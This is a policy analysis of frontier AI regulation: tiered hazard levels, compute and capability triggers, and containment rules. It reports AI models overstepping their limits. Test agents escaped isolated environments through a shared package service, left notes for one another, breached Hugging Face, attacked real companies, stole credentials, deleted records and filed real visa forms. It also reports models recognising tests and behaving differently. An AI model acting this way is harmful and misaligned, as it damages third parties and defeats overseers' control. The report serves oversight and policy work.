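Amodei called his principles an early outline, and they are not a bill. Anthropic has a commercial interest in a law, because it would make competitors bear costs that Anthropic has already accepted, having begun working with embedded evaluators. That is no reason to reject the principles, but a legislature should get independent advice on where to set the thresholds.

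### Proposals in Congress

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released an AI safety framework on October 7, 2026. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) described it as a set of principles for Congress, and it has no statutory text. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that NIST write and regularly update measurable standards for systems that could cause a catastrophe. Developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit had confirmed that it met the standards.

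Cantwell's framework calls for safeguards in proportion to the risk, with closer review of systems that show dangerous abilities or could improve themselves in ways that evade safety controls. It does not propose numbered levels, but NIST could develop it into a scale of two levels or five. Open-source models, which outsiders can download and alter, would have their own standards.

The list of dangers has also grown. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from the Office of Senator Reed, describes an earlier bipartisan plan that covered biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. Cantwell adds loss of human control, automated improvement, and agents that escape from secure test environments.

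Another group of senators chose a general duty of care. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on September 10 that members of both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. Four days later Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that the negotiators wanted to impose this duty on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

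The Senate draft seems to have lost its place since then. On December 4, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious frontier AI bills in Congress, and it was not among them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how far the government would set the standard:

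- The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) dates from July, when Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, led the bill with the Democrat Lori Trahan. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model before release.
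- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would make models meet safety standards set by the government, with federal evaluators inside the companies. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a developer's models gain in ability.

Hashim and colleagues don't mention a graded scale in any of the three. The SAFE AI Act could probably add one most easily, because it provides for a body to write the standards and for evaluators to apply them. But most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim considers far too long given the pace of AI. The November outline sets a six-month deadline only for publishing the levels, so its scale might not bind anyone much sooner.

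### California and the United Kingdom

California has moved further than Congress, partly because it already had a law to build on. On September 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies and "kill switches" that let developers shut down their systems. Colvin (2026), in *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals*, reported that Newsom also called on the federal government to act, since a state has limited power over a global technology.

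California published recommendations for stronger rules on November 18. The Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* summarizes them as baseline standards written by the state, with independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. Developers would need independently verified containment plans. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement. Because a baseline is a single minimum, California would treat all covered models alike unless the legislature added levels above it.

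The governor has signed two related bills. One creates independent verification organisations and the other creates a state register of AI auditors. The mandatory standards are only recommendations, but the governor-elect has promised to work on them with the legislature from January 2027.

The British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on the same day as California's. *Guardrails for growth* starts from the fact that the United Kingdom has no law on frontier AI safety. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models, but it is not a regulator and depends on developers' cooperation. It has no guarantee of seeing a model before release and no power to act if its assessment differs from the company's.

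The committee, which has members from three parties, identified ten gaps. The first is that nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. The UK also lacks:

- a legal right of access to models;
- independent verification of safety claims;
- adequate controls on training, containment and internal deployment;
- evidence of safety before release;
- compulsory incident reports;
- a power to restrict or halt deployment;
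- sufficient safeguards for releases that nobody can undo, such as publishing a model's weights;
- adequate rules on liability and redress;
- sufficient protection for whistleblowers.

The order makes sense because an inspector with full access to a model still needs to know how much risk is too much. The committee wants the government to make that decision and answer to Parliament for it. The reasoning behind the November outline in the United States is similar. The British report, which has no legal force, recommends five approaches together, including targeted rules for known risks and a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, rather than centring its plan on a scale of hazard levels.

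### Fixed levels or a general duty

A duty of care obliges a developer to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. The developer chooses the steps, and a court or regulator decides, often after an accident, whether they were good enough. With fixed levels, a public body decides in advance what each kind of model requires.

The main argument for levels is that they let an examiner find a missing safeguard while there is still time to add it. A court can award damages after a cyberattack, but no award would make up for a pandemic, and a developer could not pay for the losses. Levels also spare a careful developer from guessing what a judge will later call reasonable.

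Levels can also clarify terms that a general law leaves vague. The Bureau of AI points out that California's "emergency" and the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" both lack a description of the evidence that would meet them. An official would have to decide under pressure, and tying the top of a scale to particular test results or events would provide a basis for that decision.

Supporters of a general duty of care can reply that the government does not know enough to write the levels. Anthropic understood its own models better than any agency could, and still concluded that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat steps. A list of levels covers only the dangers its writers thought of. If a model learned to hide its mistakes from its supervisors and no level mentioned this, its developer could meet every requirement and release the model. Under a duty of care, the developer would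 have to act once it knew of the problem, whether or not a regulator had foreseen it.

A mistake in the scale would also spread further than one company's misjudgement. If the agencies put a threshold too high, every developer could lawfully operate with too little protection. And if the law treated compliance with a level as a complete defence, developers would have no legal reason to do more than it required.

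But courts deciding whether a company met its duty of care often look at what is customary in the industry, and Stelling and colleagues found that AI companies' safety frameworks are weak by the standards of other hazardous industries. Courts that relied on custom could end up approving the practices the duty was supposed to improve. Lawsuits would also take years to establish what the duty required, while new models appear every few months.

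Which approach works better therefore depends largely on the danger. Fixed levels are better for biological weapons and cyberattacks, where experts can describe the harmful ability and test for it. For loss of control, the tests are too immature to rely on alone, and a general duty would at least oblige developers to respond to what they find. This evidence fits the British committee's view that no single approach is sufficient. A law could require the safeguards for a model's level as a minimum and keep the general duty for risks the levels don't cover.

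### The proposals compared

The table lists the SAFE AI Act as the bill in Congress with the most extensive government standards.

| Proposal | Scale | Who sets it | Who checks | Reporting | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2023 | Four levels | National authorities and an international agency | The same bodies | Incident reports to the national authority | Advocacy blueprint |
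| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Hazard levels, number open | NIST with other agencies and national laboratories | Federal examiners inside companies | Incidents, for defence contractors | Policy outline, issuer unknown |
| Anthropic's request, June 2026 | One threshold of computation and company size | Congress | At least one independent evaluator | Published summaries of test results | Company proposal |
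| Amodei's principles, November 2026 | No levels; limits on speed | Congress | Auditors and embedded evaluators | Risk assessments | Early outline |
| Cantwell's framework | Risk-based standards, no numbered levels | NIST | Government and independent experts | Serious failures | Principles, no bill text |
| Bipartisan Senate draft | General duty of care | Congress | Unclear | Unclear | Apparently stalled |
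| SAFE AI Act | Government standards, no levels described | Commerce Department | Federal evaluators inside companies | Compulsory incident reports | House discussion draft |
| California's recommendations | One baseline | The state | Independent verifiers | Not part of the summarized recommendations | Awaiting legislation in 2027 |
| UK Commons committee | Risk thresholds and a duty to prevent harm | Government, answerable to Parliament | Independent verifiers | Compulsory incident reports | Recommendations to the government |

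## How a model is assigned to a level

To sort models into levels, a regulator needs a trigger, a measurable fact that moves a model from one level to another. Laws and proposals use four kinds of trigger: the amount of computation used in training, the abilities a model shows in tests, the size of its developer, and past incidents. A developer can work out the amount of computation before training begins. Testing requires at least a partly trained model, and information about incidents becomes available last.

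### Training compute

Developers measure training compute by counting arithmetic operations. Pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text, takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model that uses 400 billion weights for each token and trains on 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds, adds to the total.

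| Rule | Threshold in operations | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union, AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | In force |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act and its decree | At least 10²⁶ | In force |
| Future of Life Institute, 2023 | 10²⁶ for ASL-3, 10²⁷ for ASL-4 | Proposal |
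| Anthropic, June 2026 | More than 10²⁵, plus a test of company size | Proposal |

Under *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025), the compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. The law covers a developer as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past the threshold. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same compute threshold (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *The RAISE Act*). The state's governor signed the final amendment in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

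The European threshold is lower and more flexible. A model above 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The Commission can exempt the model if the developer persuades it that the model lacks the abilities in question, and it can designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. California has no such power over individual models. Its Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and annually after that, whether the legislature should update the definitions.

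Computation is a particularly poor guide to the capabilities of a distilled model, which is trained on the outputs of a larger model and acquires some of its abilities with a fraction of the computation. According to JD Supra, which publishes law firms' articles, New York's act originally covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computation, while California's law did not mention them.

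### Anthropic's disclosure of December 4

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), discussed which measurements could help developers slow down together. The article also stated that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, as *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reported. This matters for every law that sets its threshold at that number. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the total includes reinforcement learning, and many of the models took considerably less.

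"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir_Nesov, a commenter on the post, thinks Anthropic's largest models may still have passed 10²⁶. If even one did, Anthropic is a frontier developer under SB 53. But the law requires a transparency report only for models above the threshold, and it encourages but does not require developers to report incidents with smaller models. A Claude model could therefore be among the most capable in the world and have no duties attached to it in California.

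The disclosure also shows how hard it is for outsiders to check how much compute a developer used. Nesov had estimated that the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and now believes that some of them took less than a third of that. A regulator relying on the earlier estimate would have put those models on the wrong side of the threshold, so regulators need access to developers' training records. Anthropic reported its figures itself, and they support its request for a lower threshold. But the company had little to gain by revealing that much of its work falls outside existing law.

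The problem is likely to grow. Kaplan expects that a developer may be able to stay at the frontier without a single training run above 10²⁶ operations, even if it does nothing to slow its research, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Computation still matters a great deal for experiments and making training data, but a threshold for one model's training run leaves out most of that computation.

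Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ operations would help for a while. Nesov guesses that the training methods introduced in 2026 are worth about a threefold increase in computation. After two gains of that size, a model that once needed 10²⁶ operations to train would need 10²⁶ ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵. After a third, it would need less than 4 × 10²⁴ and fall below the new threshold.

A lower threshold also covers more companies. In October the investor David Sacks objected to a draft bill, which he attributed to Anthropic, with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) quotes his objection that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and harm start-ups. That is a fair criticism of a fixed number with no other test, because ordinary companies will be able to afford 10²⁵ operations as chips get cheaper.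 Their models may by then be far behind the frontier, though such models can still be dangerous.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A lower loss means the model is better before it goes through reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

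| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A pretraining loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Nearly all of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 came from reinforcement learning, whose effects pretraining loss cannot measure. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. A combined capability score would help a regulator because a developer that wanted a low score would have to sell a worse product or lie about it, and 机器之心 notes that auditors can detect a lie more easily.

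### Tested capability

A capability trigger depends on what a model can do, regardless of how it was built. Developers have written most of the thresholds so far, and METR lists capability thresholds as a common element of twelve companies' policies. California's SB 53 requires large developers to define thresholds for catastrophic risk and allows them to use several tiers, but the state doesn't set any thresholds itself.

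The most direct test compares people who have the model with people who do not. In an example from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, and testers measure how much access to the model raises their success rate. The developer should choose the threshold before it sees the results, since it could otherwise pick one that its model stays under.

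These trials are expensive, and small ones give imprecise results. Suppose 5 of 50 people succeed without a model and 12 of another 50 succeed with it. The success rate rises by 14 percentage points, from 10 to 24 per cent, but the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for that gain runs from about −0.5 to 28.5 points. The result is compatible with the model giving no help and with it nearly quadrupling the success rate. With four times as many people in each group, the interval would be half as wide.

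Testers also have to draw out a model's full ability (elicitation). They give it suitable tools, instructions and time, and they may use a version that does not refuse dangerous requests, because an attacker might get past the refusals. Results also depend on the number of attempts. If a model solves a task on 10 per cent of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. A report that gave only the 10 per cent figure would make the model look much less capable than it would be for a user who could try repeatedly and recognise a correct answer.

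The regulator sets the trigger for stricter safeguards below the dangerous level of ability, to allow for what testers miss and what the model gains before the next test. The size of this safety margin depends on how fast models improve. Anthropic gave up its old sixfold margin in effective compute, but a regulator could define the margin by test results instead. For example, it could require stricter safeguards once a model completed half the steps of a dangerous task. That would be easier to check, although nobody knows how quickly a model will get from half the steps to all of them.

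A result also goes out of date when the developer changes the model. OpenAI reconsiders its reports on its most capable models at least every six months under EU rules, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. It must revise a report if further training changes the model's abilities or if new integrations increase the risk, since a new tool can make a model more dangerous without any change to its weights. In California, the developer decides when a modified model is different enough to need new disclosures.

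There is no standard method for assigning a model to a level. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that even weapons and cyber capability, the areas with the most testing so far, have no agreed evaluation methods. Two developers can therefore use different tasks, participants and amounts of elicitation, and assign equally capable models to different levels. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities relevant to automated AI research were also getting harder to measure. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model under ASL-3 but thought the decision process was breaking down and would not reliably give the right answer for Opus 5.

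### Models that recognise a test

Test results are harder to trust if the model knows it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. In a pair with one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would give the test the higher rating about 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the human comparison group reached 92 per cent. Frontier models have improved a great deal since that study, so current ones would probably score higher.

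Test awareness can complicate a safety rating, as Anthropic's latest results show. The company ran an automated audit for misaligned behaviour on four recent models, where lower scores are better. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. Kaplan took this as early evidence that larger pretrained models are easier to align. But 机器之心 reports that Fable 5.2 also had the highest score for test awareness, so it may have behaved well partly because it recognised the audit, and the audit scores can't be used to distinguish this from an effect of model size.

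Some test results are useful even when a model can recognise that it is being tested. A model cannot demonstrate an ability it does not have, so a strong performance is good evidence of danger unless the model had memorised the answers. A weak performance is much less informative, because the model might be performing below its ability. Restraint in a test is weaker evidence still, because behaviour can change with the situation more easily than ability can. A regulator could reasonably raise a model's level on one convincing result but ask for several kinds of evidence before lowering it, including records of real use and studies of its internal workings.

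### Developer size

A developer's size is the easiest trigger to check because accountants already measure revenue. In California, a frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. New York's original law set a threshold of $100 million in spending on computation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced this with California's revenue test.

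The revenue figure does not show how dangerous a model is, and it comes from the previous year. A start-up that earned $50 million in 2025 and $3 billion in 2026 would not count as large under either law until January 2027. The test also works poorly for developers that give their models away, since they may have many users but little revenue. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and that new legislation may then be needed.

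SB 53 reduces this problem by keeping some duties for all frontier developers. Small developers must still publish basic information about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents, while only large ones need a full safety framework. Size is a reasonable basis for deciding how much paperwork a company has to do, but it would be a bad basis for deciding how well a developer must protect a model that can help make a weapon.

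### Past incidents

No law or proposal described so far assigns levels mainly by incidents, though *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would test its levels against them. An incident is strong evidence of an ability because the model has already used it outside a test, for example by breaking into a company's network. After such an incident, a standard could automatically move the model up a level until an examiner has reviewed the case.

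When a model's level is based on incident counts, the harm may already have happened by the time the level is assigned. The counts also depend on the developer noticing and reporting incidents, and a model with many users will have more incidents than an equally dangerous one with few.

Incidents are useful for raising a model's level, but their absence gives little support for lowering it. If a model has gone through 1,000 independent runs without an escape, the true escape rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a million runs would produce about 3,000 escapes. This estimate holds only if later runs resemble the earlier ones, which is doubtful if users keep giving the model new tools.

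### One model under several schemes

A hypothetical model uses 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations in pretraining and 2.4 × 10²⁵ in reinforcement learning, for a total of 6 × 10²⁵. In tests, it gives people with basic technical training substantial help in making a known biological weapon. Its developer earns $2 billion a year.

| Scheme | Classification | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumed to pose systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ operations |
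| California and New York | Not a frontier model | Not more than 10²⁶ operations |
| South Korea | Below the threshold for safety duties | Fewer than 10²⁶ operations |
| Future of Life Institute | ASL-3 | A substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse |
| Anthropic's current policy | At least ASL-3 safeguards | Significant help with known weapons |
| Anthropic's June proposal | Covered, with no level | More than 10²⁵ operations and a large developer |
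| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Undecided, but probably an upper level | Help with weapons of mass destruction |

This model's classification under the Future of Life Institute's scheme is based on the assumption that meeting either the hardware trigger or the capability trigger is enough. The scheme's table lists both triggers without a rule for combining them. If a model had to meet both, this model would miss ASL-3 for lack of computation, despite its test results.

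The schemes differ most on whether the model's help with weapons, the most important fact about it, affects its classification. In California, New York and South Korea it does not. The California and New York laws would cover the model if its developer added slightly more than 4 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning to improve its poetry, even though this would make it no more dangerous. They would cover a harmless model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations from the start.

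The EU reaches a sensible answer here, but it does so based on training compute rather than the model's biological abilities. If a model with the same abilities had been trained with 6 × 10²⁴ operations, the presumption would not apply, and the Commission would have to find out about the model and designate it. The two capability-based schemes would give the same answer as before, but they depend on somebody running the right test. A developer with no legal duty to test might never discover what its model can do.

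Compute and capability therefore work better in sequence. A low compute threshold, or a score on a general capability index, could determine which models must be tested, and the results could then determine the level. A few harmless models would be tested unnecessarily, at some cost to their developers, but the tests would quickly show that they needed nothing further. Leaving a model like the hypothetical one unclassified would be a bigger mistake.

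### Who decides the level

The developer knows the model best, can test it during training and employs the people best at eliciting its capabilities. But it also pays for any stricter safeguards, so it has a reason to prefer a low level. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading companies' frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority over decisions. A company with vague thresholds and no clear decision-maker can easily resolve doubts in its own favour.

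California's SB 53 largely leaves the decision to the developer. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design and carry out their risk management while public bodies verify their claims. The argument for it is that AI changes quickly and governments do not yet have the evidence to write good rules. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence, but it does so slowly, and the evidence will be hard to compare if every company defines its own thresholds.

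A government agency would be more independent and could use classified knowledge of weapons. But the Institute for Security and Technology observed in June that governments lack the necessary model access, testing methods and skilled staff. It added that there were about five frontier developers, few enough that government testing could be faster than building a private industry of assessors. It also warned that an agency that keeps updating its standards is open to influence from the companies with the most expertise. Public consultation on each change is one protection against this.

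The US Department of Energy already has a workable compromise for nuclear facilities, where the contractor assigns the hazard category but must use the government's method. For AI, an agency would set the thresholds and the minimum quality of the tests. The developer would run the tests and propose a level, and the agency could repeat them and overrule the developer. This uses the developer's knowledge of the model without letting it choose the standard. It also needs fewer government staff than having the agency do all the testing itself, though the agency would still need enough experts to recognise a poor test.

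### When the evidence is unclear

Many results will not settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, so the default for inconclusive results matters a great deal. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal framework required an evaluation by CAISI before release, but CAISI could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed a deadline. Under that system, the developer benefits when results are inconclusive or when CAISI is short of staff. Anthropic did the reverse with Claude Opus 4, which it released under ASL-3 because it could not rule out the danger.

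A simple calculation supports the cautious default when safeguards are cheap compared with the possible harm. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the dangerous ability, *H* the expected loss if it has the ability and no safeguards, and *S* the cost of safeguards that would prevent the loss. The safeguards are worth having if *p* × *H* is greater than *S*. If *S* is $20 million and *H* is $1 billion, they are worth having whenever *p* is above 2 per cent, so waiting until the model is more likely than not to have the ability would be far too late.

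By the same calculation, not every doubt justifies the strictest measures. Cancelling a release might cost billions, so it would be justified only if the probability of harm or the possible loss were much larger. The loss could well be large enough for a model that might help to start a pandemic, but not for one that might slightly improve fraudulent emails.

If tests don't settle which of two levels a model belongs in, a regulator could assign the higher one provisionally. The model would get that level's safeguards while testing continued, and the agency would set a date for a new decision. The developer could submit evidence for the lower level at any time, as it can when it contests the EU's presumption of systemic risk. If the date passed without a clear answer, the higher level would stay in place. This would give the developer a strong reason to pay for better tests. The agency would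 need enough staff to judge those tests, or harmless models would remain under costly restrictions.

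## Containment and isolated test environments

The standard has to specify how tightly developers must contain models at each level. Containment has five parts: protecting the weights from theft, limiting the model's network access and permissions, keeping test systems off the internet, monitoring, and controlling the developer's own use of the model. The standard could tighten all five as the level rises. The table gives one possible version, made up mostly of measures that developers or government agencies already use or recommend.

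| Measure | Lower level | Middle level | Upper level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Access only for staff who need it | Few copies, two-person approval, limits on outgoing data | Isolated network; defence against state hackers and insiders |
| Network access in tests | Internet through a monitored gateway | A short list of approved destinations | None, including through shared internal services |
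| Permissions | Only the tools the task needs | Single-use machines as well | Human approval for risky actions as well |
| Monitoring | Logs that staff review | Real-time alerts, with staff on call | Automatic blocking as well as alerts |
| Internal deployment | A record of every use | Safety tests before first use | An outside check before first use and after any escape |

Developers often switch off a model's safeguards during cybersecurity tests to draw out its full ability. A biosafety laboratory takes more precautions when it performs a riskier procedure with the same organism. A standard could likewise require any test without safeguards to use the containment of the next level up.

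### Protecting the weights

RAND's five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5, differ in the strongest attacker the developer can expect to stop.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate effort |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
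| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The attacker's budget grows tenfold from SL3 to SL4 and a hundredfold from SL4 to SL5. At the middle levels, a developer mainly has to keep fewer copies of the weights, give fewer people access to them and watch for disloyal staff. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does not cover sophisticated insiders, so it falls short of SL3 on that point. SL5 calls for completely isolated networks and physical limits on how fast data can leave them. Few companies could build such defences without a government's help. A later RAND study examines what the US government and developers can each do to strengthen security.

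A limit on the rate of outgoing data is one of the easier safeguards to put into a rule, because an inspector can measure it. If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, a thief could copy them in under six hours at 100 megabytes a second, but would need 23 days at 1 megabyte a second.

RAND's scale covers people who want to steal a model. In 2026, developers also had to deal with models that attacked systems from the inside, starting with access that an outside hacker might need months to gain.

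### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models breached Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well they could find and exploit security flaws. A research model for internal use only was responsible for most of the breach, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest. OpenAI published a technical report on the breach in August, which Underhill (2026) covered in *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face*.

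The tests ran in an isolated environment without direct internet access. Agents could install software only through an internal package service. Many test environments shared this service, and flaws in it gave the agents a way out.

Warnings had begun two months earlier, according to OpenAI. In May, agents in training runs started leaving notes for one another in the package service, and by May 26 some had used the service to reach the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed both, but the leaders of incident response did not realize how significant the notes were. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue.

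A week later, the agents' activity overloaded the service. Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it, so OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the known routes to the internet and resumed testing on July 7. The next day, agents reached the internet again through another previously unknown flaw.

From there they targeted Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, because they inferred that it might hold material relevant to their test. Between July 11 and 13 they broke in by using login credentials left exposed online and exploiting flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. They ran code on 41 of its production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

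Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing the source. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a monitoring system that uses language models to sort security alerts, and describes a log of more than 17,000 events. OpenAI's own alert came on July 19, after its agents had attacked its internal systems, and its staff connected the two attacks the next day. By then, 12 days had passed since the July escape and 55 since agents first got out through the package service.

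### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI disclosed the breach on July 21, and Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. On the first day of the review, the company found signs of internet access and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. It identified three incidents the next day and published them on July 30. On September 9 it added a fourth incident, from January.

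In all four, a Claude model was trying to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access. An outside partner, Irregular, had built the test environments, and a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet without either company knowing.

| Model | What it did | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Unauthorized access to third parties' systems |
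| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, in four runs | Stolen credentials, access to several hundred rows of production data, deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in the public repository for Python software | 15 systems ran it; the model used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Unauthorized access, until the model identified the target as real and stopped |

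The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach in July had noticed nothing. The earliest of the first three incidents dated from April and had gone undiscovered for about three months. Anthropic did not find the January incident until August, because the automated search in July had missed a set of transcripts. It came across them while gathering material for METR's independent investigation. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as severe.

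Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had treated real systems as part of a simulation. By September it considered this too generous and concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way, dismissing strong evidence that they were on the real internet, and had been reckless in pursuing their task.

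The September conclusion is better supported because Anthropic had by then rerun parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Claude Mythos 5 continued when the signs of a real environment became clearer and stopped only when they were unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it continued the attack in most reruns. Even so, Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as planned.

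In a related case with a different cause, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on August 4 that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. The network boundary held, but the limits on what the model could do online failed.

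### Meta, Google and the visa applications

Meta and Google also disclosed escapes. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) lists both among the companies whose models left test environments and hacked real organisations. Meta's model breached one outside firm during security testing in a case linked to a sandbox error, and Google's Gemini hacked three companies. Johnson adds that many researchers at the frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer. This is speculation, but Anthropic's first search for such incidents missed one.

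The last case involved no break-in. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model under test filed 20 visa applications through the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. It also sent a fabricated homicide report to the authorities in Philadelphia. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the agents were supposed to work in practice environments, but these failed to load. The agents still had live web access and submitted incomplete forms to the real site.

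Nobody had processed the applications when the problem came to light. Anthropic disclosed it after reviewing its tests and its internal use of Claude. Its report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), calls the impact of this and similar cases minimal and considers them much less severe than the break-ins. The White House nevertheless demanded incident reports and corrective action, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's AI Model Triggers White House Crackdown After Filing 20 Visas* (2026).

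Nineteen of the applications came in August, after Anthropic had already disclosed three incidents and halted its cybersecurity tests. Tests of office work apparently kept live web access because they seemed harmless. The company has since cut that access for internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). An isolation rule should therefore depend on what the model can do and reach, whatever the subject of the test.

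### Requirements the cases suggest

Before a test begins, a developer should have to prove that the environment is isolated. The developer could try to reach outside systems from every machine the model can use and record that each attempt fails. This check takes little effort and would probably have exposed the open connection in all four of Anthropic's incidents. The test should also end if a practice site fails to load.

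OpenAI's environment would have passed the same check, because it blocked direct access. For more capable models, testers would also have to attack the shared services around the environment, assuming that some contain unknown flaws. The proof would also need frequent renewal because, according to OpenAI, gaps often appear by accident, through several unrelated changes over days or weeks.

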